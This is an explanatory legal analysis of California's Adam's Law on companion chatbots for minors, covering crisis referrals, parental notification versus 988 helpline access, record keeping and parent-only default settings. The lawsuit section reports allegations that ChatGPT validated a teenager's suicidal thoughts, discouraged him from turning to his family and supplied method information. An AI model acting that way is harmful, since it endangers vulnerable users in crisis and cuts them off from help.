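# Crisis protocols and parental notification under California's Adam's Law (SB 1119)

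## What is Adam's Law, and whom does it cover?

Adam's Law (Senate Bill 1119) is a California statute that sets rules for companion chatbots used by people under 18. Companion chatbots are AI systems that talk in a human-like way and can keep up something like a relationship with a user over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements for companies begin on 1 July 2027.

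From that July, a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must have a documented procedure for the risk of suicide and self-harm that includes a timely and clear referral to a crisis service. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct connection to 988 (the national telephone, text and chat line for people in suicidal crisis) or an equivalent helpline, or both. The company can therefore meet this second duty without telling a parent.

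Certain protections will be on by default, including a block on the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and a daily time limit. Only a parent may change these settings. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not require anyone to tell a parent that a child has turned a protection off. The June 2026 version did, and press reports have attributed that requirement to the enacted law.

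### Which chatbots and which companies

Adam's Law uses the definition of a companion chatbot in SB 243, California's first law on the subject, in force since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) applies the term to an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

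Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, point out that the word "capable" makes the law's coverage depend on what a system can do. A product that its maker sells for another purpose is still covered if it can recall a user's past interactions and meet the user's social needs when prompted. Eichen and Leong therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

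The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis dated 1 July 2026, gives ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples of general systems that can be companion chatbots. Many such assistants speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter the user. The committee's staff also noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has promoted ChatGPT as a companion and announced that it can "act like a friend". The law is named after a boy who used ChatGPT, so it would be strange if it excluded ChatGPT. Still, the statute names no product, and the maker of an assistant with no memory between conversations would have a better argument that the law does not cover it.

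Adam's Law keeps the exclusions in SB 243, which are narrower than they look. One exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. Because of the word "only", an assistant that summarises textbooks but also talks a teenager through a breakup does not qualify. Bots inside video games are exempt if they keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A stand-alone voice-activated speaker is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor tends to draw emotional responses from them.

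Adam's Law adds two exclusions that depend on who provides the chatbot. It does not cover a college or university that offers a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, or an entity that offers one exclusively to its own employees, contractors or other personnel for work. The education exclusion covers only postsecondary institutions, so it would not apply to a high school that gave its pupils a companion chatbot.

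Anyone else who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California is an "operator", wherever its offices are. Its duties depend on whether it admits children. An operator that identifies children and keeps them out must follow the rule on determining age, publish a high-level description of how it does so, and face enforcement if it fails. The crisis procedure for children and the parental settings do not apply to it, but it would still have to meet the general duties of SB 243, including a self-harm protocol that covers users of every age. Some companies may prefer to exclude children. Character.AI, a companion app that faced several lawsuits over young users, had announced a ban on users under 18 well before the bill passed, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

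Adam's Law defines a "child" as anyone under 18 and a "parent" as a parent or legal guardian. The parent of an emancipated minor (a person under 18 whom the law treats as independent of their parents) does not count as a parent for that minor's own chatbot use. An emancipated 17-year-old is therefore still a child under the statute but has nobody who counts as a parent. Because only a parent may change the default settings, the statute, read literally, lets nobody change them until that user turns 18.

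### From a lawsuit to a statute

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita in southern California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court. According to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*, the suit accuses the defendants of defective design and inadequate warning, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also claims wrongful death and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The parents allege that over several months ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him information about methods. These remain allegations, but the bill's authors treated them as settled in *A Victory for Children*, the California State Senate's press release on the bill's passage, writing that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

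On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated before a single judge because they share questions of fact and law. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who asked for coordination had argued that the cases concern the same design choices, including a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. Adam's Law requires operators to switch off or restrain several of these features for children.

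In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the litigation as still under way that day. One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI has argued in its filings, a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The Legislature acted before the courts had decided this question.

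California's first response came in October 2025 with SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. The law requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled. To run a companion chatbot, an operator must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. SB 243 does not require operators to alert a parent.

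Many campaigners had wanted a different bill. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexually explicit exchanges. The Sacramento Bee reporter Wolffe wrote in *Companion chatbots will need to refer CA users to 988* that Adam Raine's parents were among its backers. The word "foreseeably" would make the bill difficult to comply with, because a company can reduce the chance that a language model will produce a harmful reply but can hardly promise that it never will. Newsom vetoed the bill that October, objecting in his veto message that such broad restrictions might unintentionally prevent minors from using these products at all. He promised to build on SB 243 by developing a bill the following year that would let young people use AI safely.

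Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure that would have put a full set of chatbot rules to California's voters. A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations criticised the measure's contents and the process, arguing that such rules should go through the Legislature. The two sponsors then halted the effort, but much of its framework survived, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill as attempts to build on it.

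Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026. The parallel bill, AB 2023, came from Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and started with identical language, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026). Only SB 1119 went to the governor, under the name Adam's Law and with all three legislators as its authors. In July, a coalition of trade associations under the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended, calling its obligations too prescriptive. The industry group TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243, and some child safety groups wanted it stronger.

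The Senate approved an earlier version of the bill 39 to 0, and the text changed considerably over the summer. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly passed the amended bill 64 to 4, and the Senate accepted the amendments, again by 39 to 0. Newsom signed it ten days later, together with 12 other bills on children's safety online, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

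### How an operator learns that a user is a child

SB 243's special duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows, so an operator that never asks about age may owe them to very few people. Adam's Law instead requires every operator to either determine its users' ages or treat all of them as children. Eichen and Leong contrast this with chatbot laws in many other states, where the protections for minors do not apply until a company is aware, or should be aware, that it is dealing with one.

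The main method relies on a separate statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 243 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Under that act, the operating system of a phone or computer collects the user's age during account setup. When the user downloads and launches an app, the app's developer must request an age signal from the operating system or the app store. The signal places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. A developer that receives the signal is legally considered to have actual knowledge of the user's age range. For a chatbot app, most of the work will be requesting the signal and attaching it to the right account.

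The signal reveals the user's age bracket but not their birth date, which is good for privacy, but it can be no more accurate than the age entered at setup. A child using a parent's phone would presumably be identified as an adult.

The age signal may also be missing when a person opens a chatbot in a web browser. For users whose age the signal cannot establish, Adam's Law refers the operator to a standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) explains that SB 976 will restrict such feeds from 1 January 2027 unless, among other possibilities, the company has "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The Attorney General is to define a reasonable determination in regulations. The draft regulations would let companies estimate age from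 a facial image, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without disclosing anything else. Neither a user's own statement of age nor an age limit in the terms of service would be enough.

The state proposed these regulations on 15 May 2026, but they are not final. The California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments as of 24 November, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether state regulations comply with procedure, must also review them and has 30 working days to do so. SB 976 requires the Attorney General to adopt the regulations by 1 January 2027. If the review takes the full 30 working days, even regulations submitted on 24 November would have missed that date by more than a week. Operators with many web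 users may therefore enter the new year without a settled test of what they must do.

An operator that does not want to determine users' ages can apply the child protections to everyone. Adults would then get the same default settings as children, including the time limits, and the operator could lift those settings only with actual knowledge that a particular user is not a child. This would be a serious drawback for a general assistant whose adult customers use it all day for work, but it may suit a small service or one that adults seldom use for long.

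### When the duties begin

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signed it, as California statutes normally do, except where a section sets its own date. The dates below come from GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text and from SB 243.

| Date | What begins or ends |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The new chapter takes effect, including the definitions, the age rule (section 21811) and the enforcement provisions (section 21816). SB 243's three special duties toward known minors end. |
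| 1 July 2027 | Section 21812 (risk assessments, crisis procedure, parent-only default settings), section 21812.5 (records and parental notice after serious self-harm) and section 21813 (advertising and data) begin. Operators also start annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention under SB 243. |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General to open a public channel for complaints, and for operators to test their safety controls with children and parents. |
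| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audit of chatbots already on the market. Operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. |

The first two rows do not fit together well because the part of Adam's Law that deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors has no delayed effective date, while the section replacing those duties does not take effect until July. On a plain reading, for the first six months of 2027 neither statute will require an operator to give a known minor a break reminder every three hours, or to take the specific measures against sexually explicit material that SB 243 requires now. The self-harm protocol for users of all ages stays in force throughout, as does the notice for anyone a chatbot might mislead into thinking it is human.

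Similarly, the age rule applies from January and lets an operator choose to treat everyone as a child, but sections 21812 and 21813 do not require the protections for children until July.

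## What must an operator do when a child raises self-harm?

Section 21812(d)(1) of Adam's Law sets out the crisis procedure for operators that admit children. The procedure includes a crisis referral and a choice between parent and helpline. Operators will also have to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be told about a crisis. Section 21812.5 covers what the operator must do after a child has died or seriously self-harmed. Both sections take effect on 1 July 2027. Neither replaces the self-harm protocol in SB 243, which is the only one of these rules now in force.

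### The protocol that already applies

The self-harm protocol in SB 243 covers users of every age. The text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires the operator to refer a user to crisis services whenever the user expresses suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of the protocol on its website.

Adam's Law leaves this rule in place. A 15-year-old who types that she wants to die should therefore get a referral today, and the operator would still have to give her one if a court blocked Adam's Law.

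SB 243 also requires operators to send annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, a figure the state will publish, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation and for prohibiting chatbot responses about it. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The reports may contain nothing else, and Adam's Law does not add parental notices to the list, so the reports will not show how often operators told a parent.

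### A referral inside the conversation

The stated purpose of the new crisis procedure is to mitigate any material risk that the chatbot will generate a statement promoting suicide or self-harm to a child. Most of the steps the statute lists respond instead to the child's own state of mind. This mismatch probably matters little, because the steps are mandatory regardless of the stated purpose.

The operator must provide "timely in-service support that provides a clear referral" to an appropriate crisis service. "In-service" presumably means within the app or chat, so a help page elsewhere on the company's website would not be enough. The statute does not define "timely", but in a live conversation, a referral made much later than the chatbot's next reply probably would not qualify.

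The enacted text also does not specify what triggers the referral. The version of 25 June 2026 required the operator to provide support once it determined that a child had expressed suicidal ideation or self-harm. Without that wording, it is unclear whether a child who writes only that nothing matters any more is entitled to a referral. SB 243 sets a minimum by requiring a referral for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. A cautious operator would set a lower threshold for children.

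The law also leaves unclear how far the support may go beyond a referral. Another part of section 21812 requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, and from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. A reply that expresses concern and gives a crisis line number is surely allowed. It is less clear whether a chatbot may talk a child through a panic attack or ask every evening how the child is feeling.

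The trade associations that opposed the bill raised a version of this problem in an April letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). They argued that the ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" did not distinguish harmful conduct from good-faith exchanges such as general wellness suggestions. The final text still does not make that distinction. It does allow chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. It also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking a safety concern to a professional or an appropriate adult. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him in a similar way.

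### Parent, helpline or both

The further step applies if the operator "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The statute does not define this threshold, and it is hard to know how a company could tell that a child has reached it. After making the determination, the operator must take "at least one" of two actions.

The operator can notify a parent if the child has a linked account. It must send the notice as soon as practicable and tell the child that the parent is being notified. This duty applies only if the notification does not "risk a threat of serious harm to the child". The statute does not specify what the notice must contain, so a bare alert that something is wrong might satisfy it. The operator does not have to confirm that the parent has read the message.

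The alternative is to give the child streamlined access to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline. The child should be able to start a call, text or chat from the device, presumably by pressing a button, whereas the basic referral could be just a telephone number. The operator does not have to contact the helpline on the child's behalf, and the section does not mention the police or other emergency services.

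Eichen and Leong also read the provision as a choice between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. When the bill passed, the California State Senate published a press release from the legislators who wrote it. The release lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" where there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, but leaves out the helpline alternative. A parent who relied on that summary would expect to hear from the company whenever their child was in imminent danger, but an operator could comply with section 21812 without ever contacting a parent.

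Some children will have no linked account, and notifying some parents will be dangerous. In both situations the helpline is the only listed action left, so operators can hardly avoid building a connection to it. Notifying parents is optional, and the exception for serious harm matters only to operators that choose to notify parents.

An operator could go further and show the helpline button with every referral, before anyone has judged a threat to be imminent. It would be strange to penalise a company for giving a child the connection too early, though a strict reader might object that the statute requires the operator to "deploy" the mechanism once it determines that a threat is imminent, and a button already on the screen is not a response to that determination. If the design is acceptable, the operator may not have to do anything new when it finds an imminent threat.

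### What children must know beforehand

Operators must tell children with linked accounts, in clear and age-appropriate terms, that a parent may be notified if the chatbot detects anything in their messages or conduct that indicates "potential risks" to their safety or well-being. Such risks could include a bad week at school. The disclosure therefore covers more than the duty to act, which requires a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.

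The difference arose during drafting. In the June version of the bill, the duty to notify parents covered a much wider range of harms. The Legislature later narrowed the duty but left the wording of the disclosure unchanged.

As a result, an operator that intends to rely on the helpline alone must still tell linked children that their parents may be notified. It could also explain its actual practice, and probably should, because a child who overestimates what a parent will be told may keep quiet. The section does not specify when the disclosure must appear, so showing it once, when the parent and child link their accounts, may be enough, although a child who sees it at 13 is unlikely to remember it at 16.

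### After a death or serious self-harm

Section 21812.5 applies if the operator has given notice under the crisis procedure, or if it "knows" of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on" that child's conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then preserve any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm, in a usable and exportable form, for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account while the account is associated with such a record. If the operator has not yet given notice, it must also notify a parent as soon as practicable, "if practicable".

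The duty to notify a parent is stronger when the operator is aware that a child has engaged in self-harm than before any harm has happened. The operator cannot offer a helpline instead, and the statute refers to "a parent of the child user" without requiring a linked account. The press release is closer to the statute here, since it also mentions notice in this situation.

The preserved records could matter a great deal to a family. Much of what the public knows about Adam Raine's last conversation with ChatGPT comes from messages his parents included in their complaint. Section 21812.5 does not itself entitle parents to a copy of the records, but it does not change any right they have to request their child's personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law.

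The words "based on" are a serious drafting weakness. On the more natural reading, the conversations must have led to the death or self-harm. An operator would then have a duty to the family only if it knew that its own product had contributed, and few companies facing a lawsuit would admit to knowing that. The words could also mean that the duty arises when the conversations themselves reveal the harm. That works for a child who returns to the chatbot and describes an injury, but makes little sense for a child who has died, since a company that learned of the death from a newspaper might then have no duty. The section would work better if knowing of the death or injury were enough to create the duty.

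The words "not yet" cause a smaller problem. Suppose an operator warns a mother in March that her son is in danger, and learns in June that he has seriously harmed himself. Because the operator has already provided notice under the crisis procedure, the text could be read to excuse it from telling her about the self-harm. A court might well treat each crisis separately, but the section does not require this.

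Section 21812.5 does not apply to operators that ban children. If a teenager gets past an adults-only chatbot's age check and dies, Adam's Law will not require the operator to notify the parents or keep the conversations, even if it later learns the user's age.

### Does the helpline route leave a record?

An operator that gives a child the helpline connection without notifying a parent probably has no duty under section 21812.5 to keep the conversation, at least until it knows of a death or serious self-harm. The duty begins when the operator "has provided notice" under section 21812(d)(1)(B), which lets it choose between the helpline connection and parental notification. In GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text, that subparagraph uses "notice" and "notification" only for the parental route, where the operator notifies the parent and tells the child that it is doing so, and uses "mechanism"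 for the helpline route.

However, the drafters cited all of subparagraph (B) when they could have cited only the clause about parents, so they may have meant either response to an imminent threat to start the three-year period. That would also be sensible policy, because a conversation alarming enough to trigger the helpline step is equally useful as evidence whichever option the operator chose.

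Section 21812.5 excuses an operator from notifying a parent after a serious injury if the operator has already provided notice under subparagraph (B). If offering a helpline counted as notice, as the broader reading holds, a company that had shown a child a helpline button would have no duty to tell the parents when that child later died. The Legislature almost certainly did not intend that. The narrower reading is better because it avoids this result and fits the ordinary meaning of "notice".

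The record-keeping requirement also gives operators a reason to prefer showing the helpline button over notifying a parent. A company that notifies a parent must keep the child's most sensitive conversations for three years, in a form that a family's lawyers could use. A company that shows only the button avoids this requirement, though it may have to keep the records for other reasons, such as a current or likely lawsuit, and some operators will keep them voluntarily.

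### One crisis protocol or two?

TechNet complained that SB 243 and the new bill required crisis protocols with different procedures for the same user behaviour. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 1 July analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2026), the group wrote that it was unclear whether operators must maintain "two parallel protocols for one situation", and which would take precedence when both applied. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might wish to align it with existing law.

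The enacted text deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, which removes two of the overlaps in TechNet's letter, on break reminders and sexual content. But it leaves both laws' crisis protocols in place. Each law also provides that its duties are cumulative, so an operator must comply with both.

TechNet's objection is weaker here than in its other examples, because neither law forbids what the other requires. An operator can write a single protocol that refers every user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, then adds the further step and the disclosures for children. An operator that treats all its users as children would not need separate provisions for them, although few of its adult users would have a parent to notify.

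The two laws' publication requirements still overlap somewhat. SB 243 requires the operator to publish "details" of its protocol, while Adam's Law requires a high-level description of the crisis procedure in a published child safety policy. The operator will have to decide how much detail is enough for each, which is inconvenient for its lawyers but should not confuse the people who build the chatbot.

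### How the wording changed

The duty to notify parents began as a firm deadline and ended as an option.

| Version of SB 1119 | When the operator had to act | Deadline for notifying a linked parent | Could a helpline replace the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2026 | Substantial risk | 24 hours | No |
| 28 April 2026 | Substantial risk that the child may suffer a covered harm | 12 hours | No |
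| 25 June 2026 | Substantial risk that the child may suffer a covered harm | 12 hours | No |
| Enacted text, 10 September 2026 | Operator determines a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable | Yes |

The 24-hour figure comes from TechNet's letter, which was out of date when the Assembly committee quoted it in July. The shorter deadline came from the Senate. In the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for a 20 April hearing, staff proposed amendments that would, among other things, reduce the time for notifying a parent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), prepared for a hearing the next day, gives the new limit as 12 hours and records that Senator Padilla had agreed to the amendments.

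Staff presented the package as a response to two groups of critics. The trade associations wanted clearer definitions of harm. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego School of Law, opposed the bill because it thought the protections were too weak, especially against emotional manipulation. A shorter deadline fits the institute's position better, but the passage the committee quotes from the institute's letter contains no request for one, so the committee may have come up with the idea itself.

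The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also considered whether compelling companies to send the notices raised a free speech problem. They concluded that the notices, including those to parents, conveyed factual information and were a minimal imposition given the state's interest in protecting children. In June, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) described the same 12-hour rule.

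The April and June versions were very broad because "covered harm" included financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination, as well as physical and severe emotional harm. Read literally, they could have required a message to the parents within 12 hours if there was a substantial risk that a chatbot would lead a child to waste money.

Those versions were narrower than the enacted law in one way, though. They covered a harm only if it was "proximately caused" by the use of a companion chatbot, which roughly means that the chatbot had to be a direct enough cause. A child who was suicidal because of bullying at school, and who merely told the chatbot about it, might have fallen outside the rule. The enacted threshold covers an imminent threat of self-harm whatever its cause, which is an improvement for the children most at risk.

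The enacted wording also makes the duty depend more on the operator's own judgement. Under the June wording, the duty depended on whether the child's account "shows" a substantial risk, so an operator that overlooked an obvious warning might have broken the rule. Now the operator has to act only once it "determines" that there is a threat. It could still face other claims for failing to look, because the law separately requires it to mitigate the risks to children that it identifies before release.

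The Assembly must have added the helpline alternative, the exception for dangerous parents and the duty to keep records in August, because the committee's detailed summary of the June text contains none of them. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the Assembly amended the bill on the floor on 17 August and again on 28 August, three days before the final votes.

The June text would have hindered record-keeping, because its default setting for children permanently deleted conversations within 48 hours. TechNet had objected to imposing that setting on every child. Dropping it made it possible to add section 21812.5.

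It is less clear who asked for the new threshold. In April the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that several of the bill's provisions, including its "crisis response expectations", lacked clear standards and were hard to apply to live conversations. They also called the test for emotional harm to a "reasonable child" incredibly difficult to interpret. Tying the notice to self-harm removed that test from the crisis procedure, and the helpline alternative relieved operators of any fixed duty to contact parents. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible explanation, but when the bill passed, its authors gave no reason for the change. Assemblymember Wicks said only that they had negotiated with stakeholders for months and had "held the line on the essential safeguards".

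SB 1119 does not define "credible" or "imminent", so it gives the industry little of the clarity it may have wanted. Legislators had seen a bill that defined its trigger, Assemblymember Pellerin's AB 1988. That bill would have applied to a "credible crisis expression", meaning a user's statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm themselves or others. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, AB 1988 also required a stricter response. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed it.

 

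### One child in three situations

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose AI assistant in the autumn of 2027 that she plans to end her life that night, and the operator determines the threat is credible and imminent. She should get a clear referral to a crisis service in the conversation, whatever her family situation.

**If the girl's account is linked to her mother's**, the operator can notify the mother, give the girl a direct connection to 988, or do both. If it notifies the mother, it must tell the girl and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Offering only the connection to 988 also complies with the law, so the mother may not find out.

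The June version's 12-hour limit would have let the company wait until Monday morning, after the time the girl had named. "As soon as practicable" has no outer limit, but it could require a much faster message in a case like this one. The statute does not specify whether an operator may first wait for an employee to review the conversation, or how long that review may take.

If the child has no linked parent account, the operator must give her a helpline connection, because it has no linked parent to notify. It has no duty to look for her parents at that point, even if she has mentioned her mother's name and workplace. The law requires operators to promote parental controls, but it does not require families to link their accounts.

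If the girl survives with serious injuries and the operator learns of them, section 21812.5 may require it to notify a parent "if practicable". The operator may have no way to reach one. The age signal from her phone gives only her age bracket, and the email address on the account is probably her own. A parent's name on a payment card might be enough to make contact practicable. The text does not specify how hard the operator must search.

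If a child's account is linked to her father's and she has told the chatbot that he beats her, notifying him could clearly put her at risk. An exception then removes the operator's duty to notify him, and the operator must offer the helpline. The exception doesn't expressly forbid notifying him, but an operator that did so could hardly claim to have followed the crisis procedure.

The case is harder if the girl has never mentioned the violence, because notifying her father is just as dangerous but the operator has no reason to suspect it. The condition depends on whether the notification risks serious harm, and the statute does not specify whether the operator's ignorance is an excuse. It also does not provide for notifying another trusted adult. If her mother lives elsewhere and has no linked account, the operator may try to reach her, but section 21812 does not require it to.

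If she seriously harms herself and section 21812.5 applies, the operator must notify "a parent" if practicable. That section does not repeat the condition about serious harm, although she may need that exception most at this point. The operator could choose her mother if it can reach her. If it can contact only the father, the literal text would require it to notify him, unless a court reads "practicable" to include the girl's safety. He could also ask for her personal information, which might include the conversations in which she described him. Section 21812.5 leaves that request to California's general privacy law and adds no protection for a child who has accused the parent making it.

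## Must parents be told when a child turns off a safety setting?

Adam's Law does not require an operator to tell a parent that a child has turned off or changed a safety setting. The bill contained that duty in June 2026, but the Legislature removed it before the final votes. The New York Times nevertheless listed such notifications among the law's contents in September. From 1 July 2027, operators will instead have to give every child a set of protective settings that only a parent may change.

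### How the duty disappeared

The 25 June version of the bill would have required operators to promote parental controls and give "prompt notice to a parent if the child modifies or disables a parental control", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). GovBuddy's copy of the enacted text keeps the duty to promote parental controls in section 21812(d)(3)(C) but omits the notice requirement. The only remaining notices to parents concern self-harm.

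The warning that operators must give children with linked accounts does not require anyone to send the parent a message, even though it covers "behavior" that indicates a risk, which arguably includes turning off a protection.

The Assembly must have removed the duty on 17 or 28 August, because LegiScan's history shows no other amendments after the June version. The authors' press release from the California State Senate lists the parent-only default settings but does not mention the alert or its removal.

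The newspaper's mistake is easy to understand, because summaries of earlier versions remained in place after the bill changed. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the enacted text on the same page, still describes yearly risk assessments and an annual public report by the Attorney General, neither of which the final text requires.

### Why the Legislature may have dropped it

The most likely explanation is that the alert seemed redundant. If only a parent can change a setting, there should be no change by the child to report.

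That reasoning is only partly right, since the June version already had both parent-only default settings and the alert. The alert applied to any parental control, including some that were not default settings. For example, the June version required operators to let parents set preferences for how the chatbot interacts with their child. If a father had told the chatbot not to role-play with his 13-year-old and she had reversed this, the operator would have had to tell him.

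The enacted text no longer requires operators to offer that kind of control. They may still offer it, but they do not have to lock it or tell a parent when a child changes it. The Legislature therefore removed most, but not all, of the need for the alert.

Industry pressure is a weaker explanation. In their April letter, from the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade associations welcomed the general approach of default protections and parental controls. They called the bill's own default settings and parental controls "detailed and prescriptive", but did not mention an alert about changed settings.

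### The settings only a parent may change

Section 21812(d)(3) covers memory, push notifications and time. The Legislature tightened some of these settings over the summer and loosened one.

| Subject | Version of 25 June 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off for every child unless a parent consented | Off, with a looser rule at 16 and 17 |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off at all times |
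| Time in one sitting | One hour on a single conversation | One hour in a single continuous session |
| Time per day | Two hours | Two hours across all the operator's companion chatbots |
| Notice if a child changes a parental control | Required | Not required |

The change from "conversation" to "session" is sensible because opening a new chat does not start a new session. The statute does not specify how long a break must last before a new session begins, so the two-hour daily limit is firmer than the session-based one.

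These limits apply whatever the child is doing. A student who spends two hours revising chemistry with a general assistant has used up the day's allowance, and the ban on push notifications has no exception for a reminder she set herself. The time limits also have no exception for a child who is describing suicidal thoughts when the hour runs out. The crisis procedure would still entitle her to a referral, but a careful operator would also leave the helpline connection on the screen after the chat closes.

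If no parent's account is linked to the child's, nobody may change the settings. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account will have a two-hour limit until he turns 18.

### Memory at 16 and 17

The block on memory is partial. The statute's definition of persistent conversational memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user, apply the user's preferences or maintain the device's configuration. With memory off, an operator could still take into account that a child mentioned suicide last week, and the chatbot could still apply her preference for simple explanations.

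For children under 16, memory stays off until a parent turns it on. From age 16, an operator may store past chats for the child to reopen and continue, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile of the child.

The statute grants this permission only from age 16, which implies that a younger child's saved chats count as memory. An operator might then have to stop a 14-year-old from returning to yesterday's history essay unless a parent allowed it, which would be harsh. The operator could argue that reopening a chat continues one conversation rather than carrying an old one into a new one.

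The statute also forbids operators to provide memory "by default" to 16- and 17-year-olds unless the operators have "effective guardrails" to keep their child safety measures from degrading. The concern is presumably that those measures work less well as a chatbot accumulates history with a user. The guardrails may include controls that stop the chatbot from using memory to reinforce, recall or extend earlier exchanges on high-risk topics. They may also include research-backed technical controls, such as limits on long back-and-forth conversations. The operator identifies the high-risk topics, and the statute does not define "effective".

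The word "unless" implies that an operator with good enough guardrails may leave memory on for a 16-year-old from the start, without asking a parent. A stricter reading would keep memory off for every child and treat the guardrails as an extra condition, but then the exception would have no effect. The June version of the bill would have required a parent's consent for every child. Adam Raine was 16, so the looser rule would have covered him, although persistent memory is one of the features criticized in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

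The exception may also prevent children from choosing stricter settings. If memory is on by default and only a parent may change a default setting, a 16-year-old who wants memory off may be unable to turn it off. The time limits raise the same problem, since under a literal reading, a girl who limits herself to 30 minutes a day is changing a default. A court would probably not penalise an operator for letting a child choose a stricter setting, but the drafters could easily have made this explicit.

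### What a linked parent can do

Adam's Law restricts what children can change, but it requires that a parent with a linked account be able to adjust each default setting. It doesn't limit how permissive a parent can be, so a parent could turn on memory and notifications and allow eight hours of use a day.

Operators must also let a parent disable access completely for a child under 16. The statute does not specify what happens to the block when the child turns 16. The operator could notice the change because the age signal moves to the next bracket, but the statute does not require the operator to keep the block or to tell the parent if it restores access.

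The statute also does not specify how a parent and child link their accounts, whether the child has to agree, or who may end the link. If a link ends, the default settings presumably return, because nobody may change them without a linked parent, and the parent's stricter choices, such as a 30-minute limit or a complete block, might disappear. The June wording would probably have required an alert, since ending the link disables the parent's controls. Under the enacted text, the parent might not find out. This is the most serious consequence of dropping the alert, and an operator could avoid it by telling the parent whenever a link ends.

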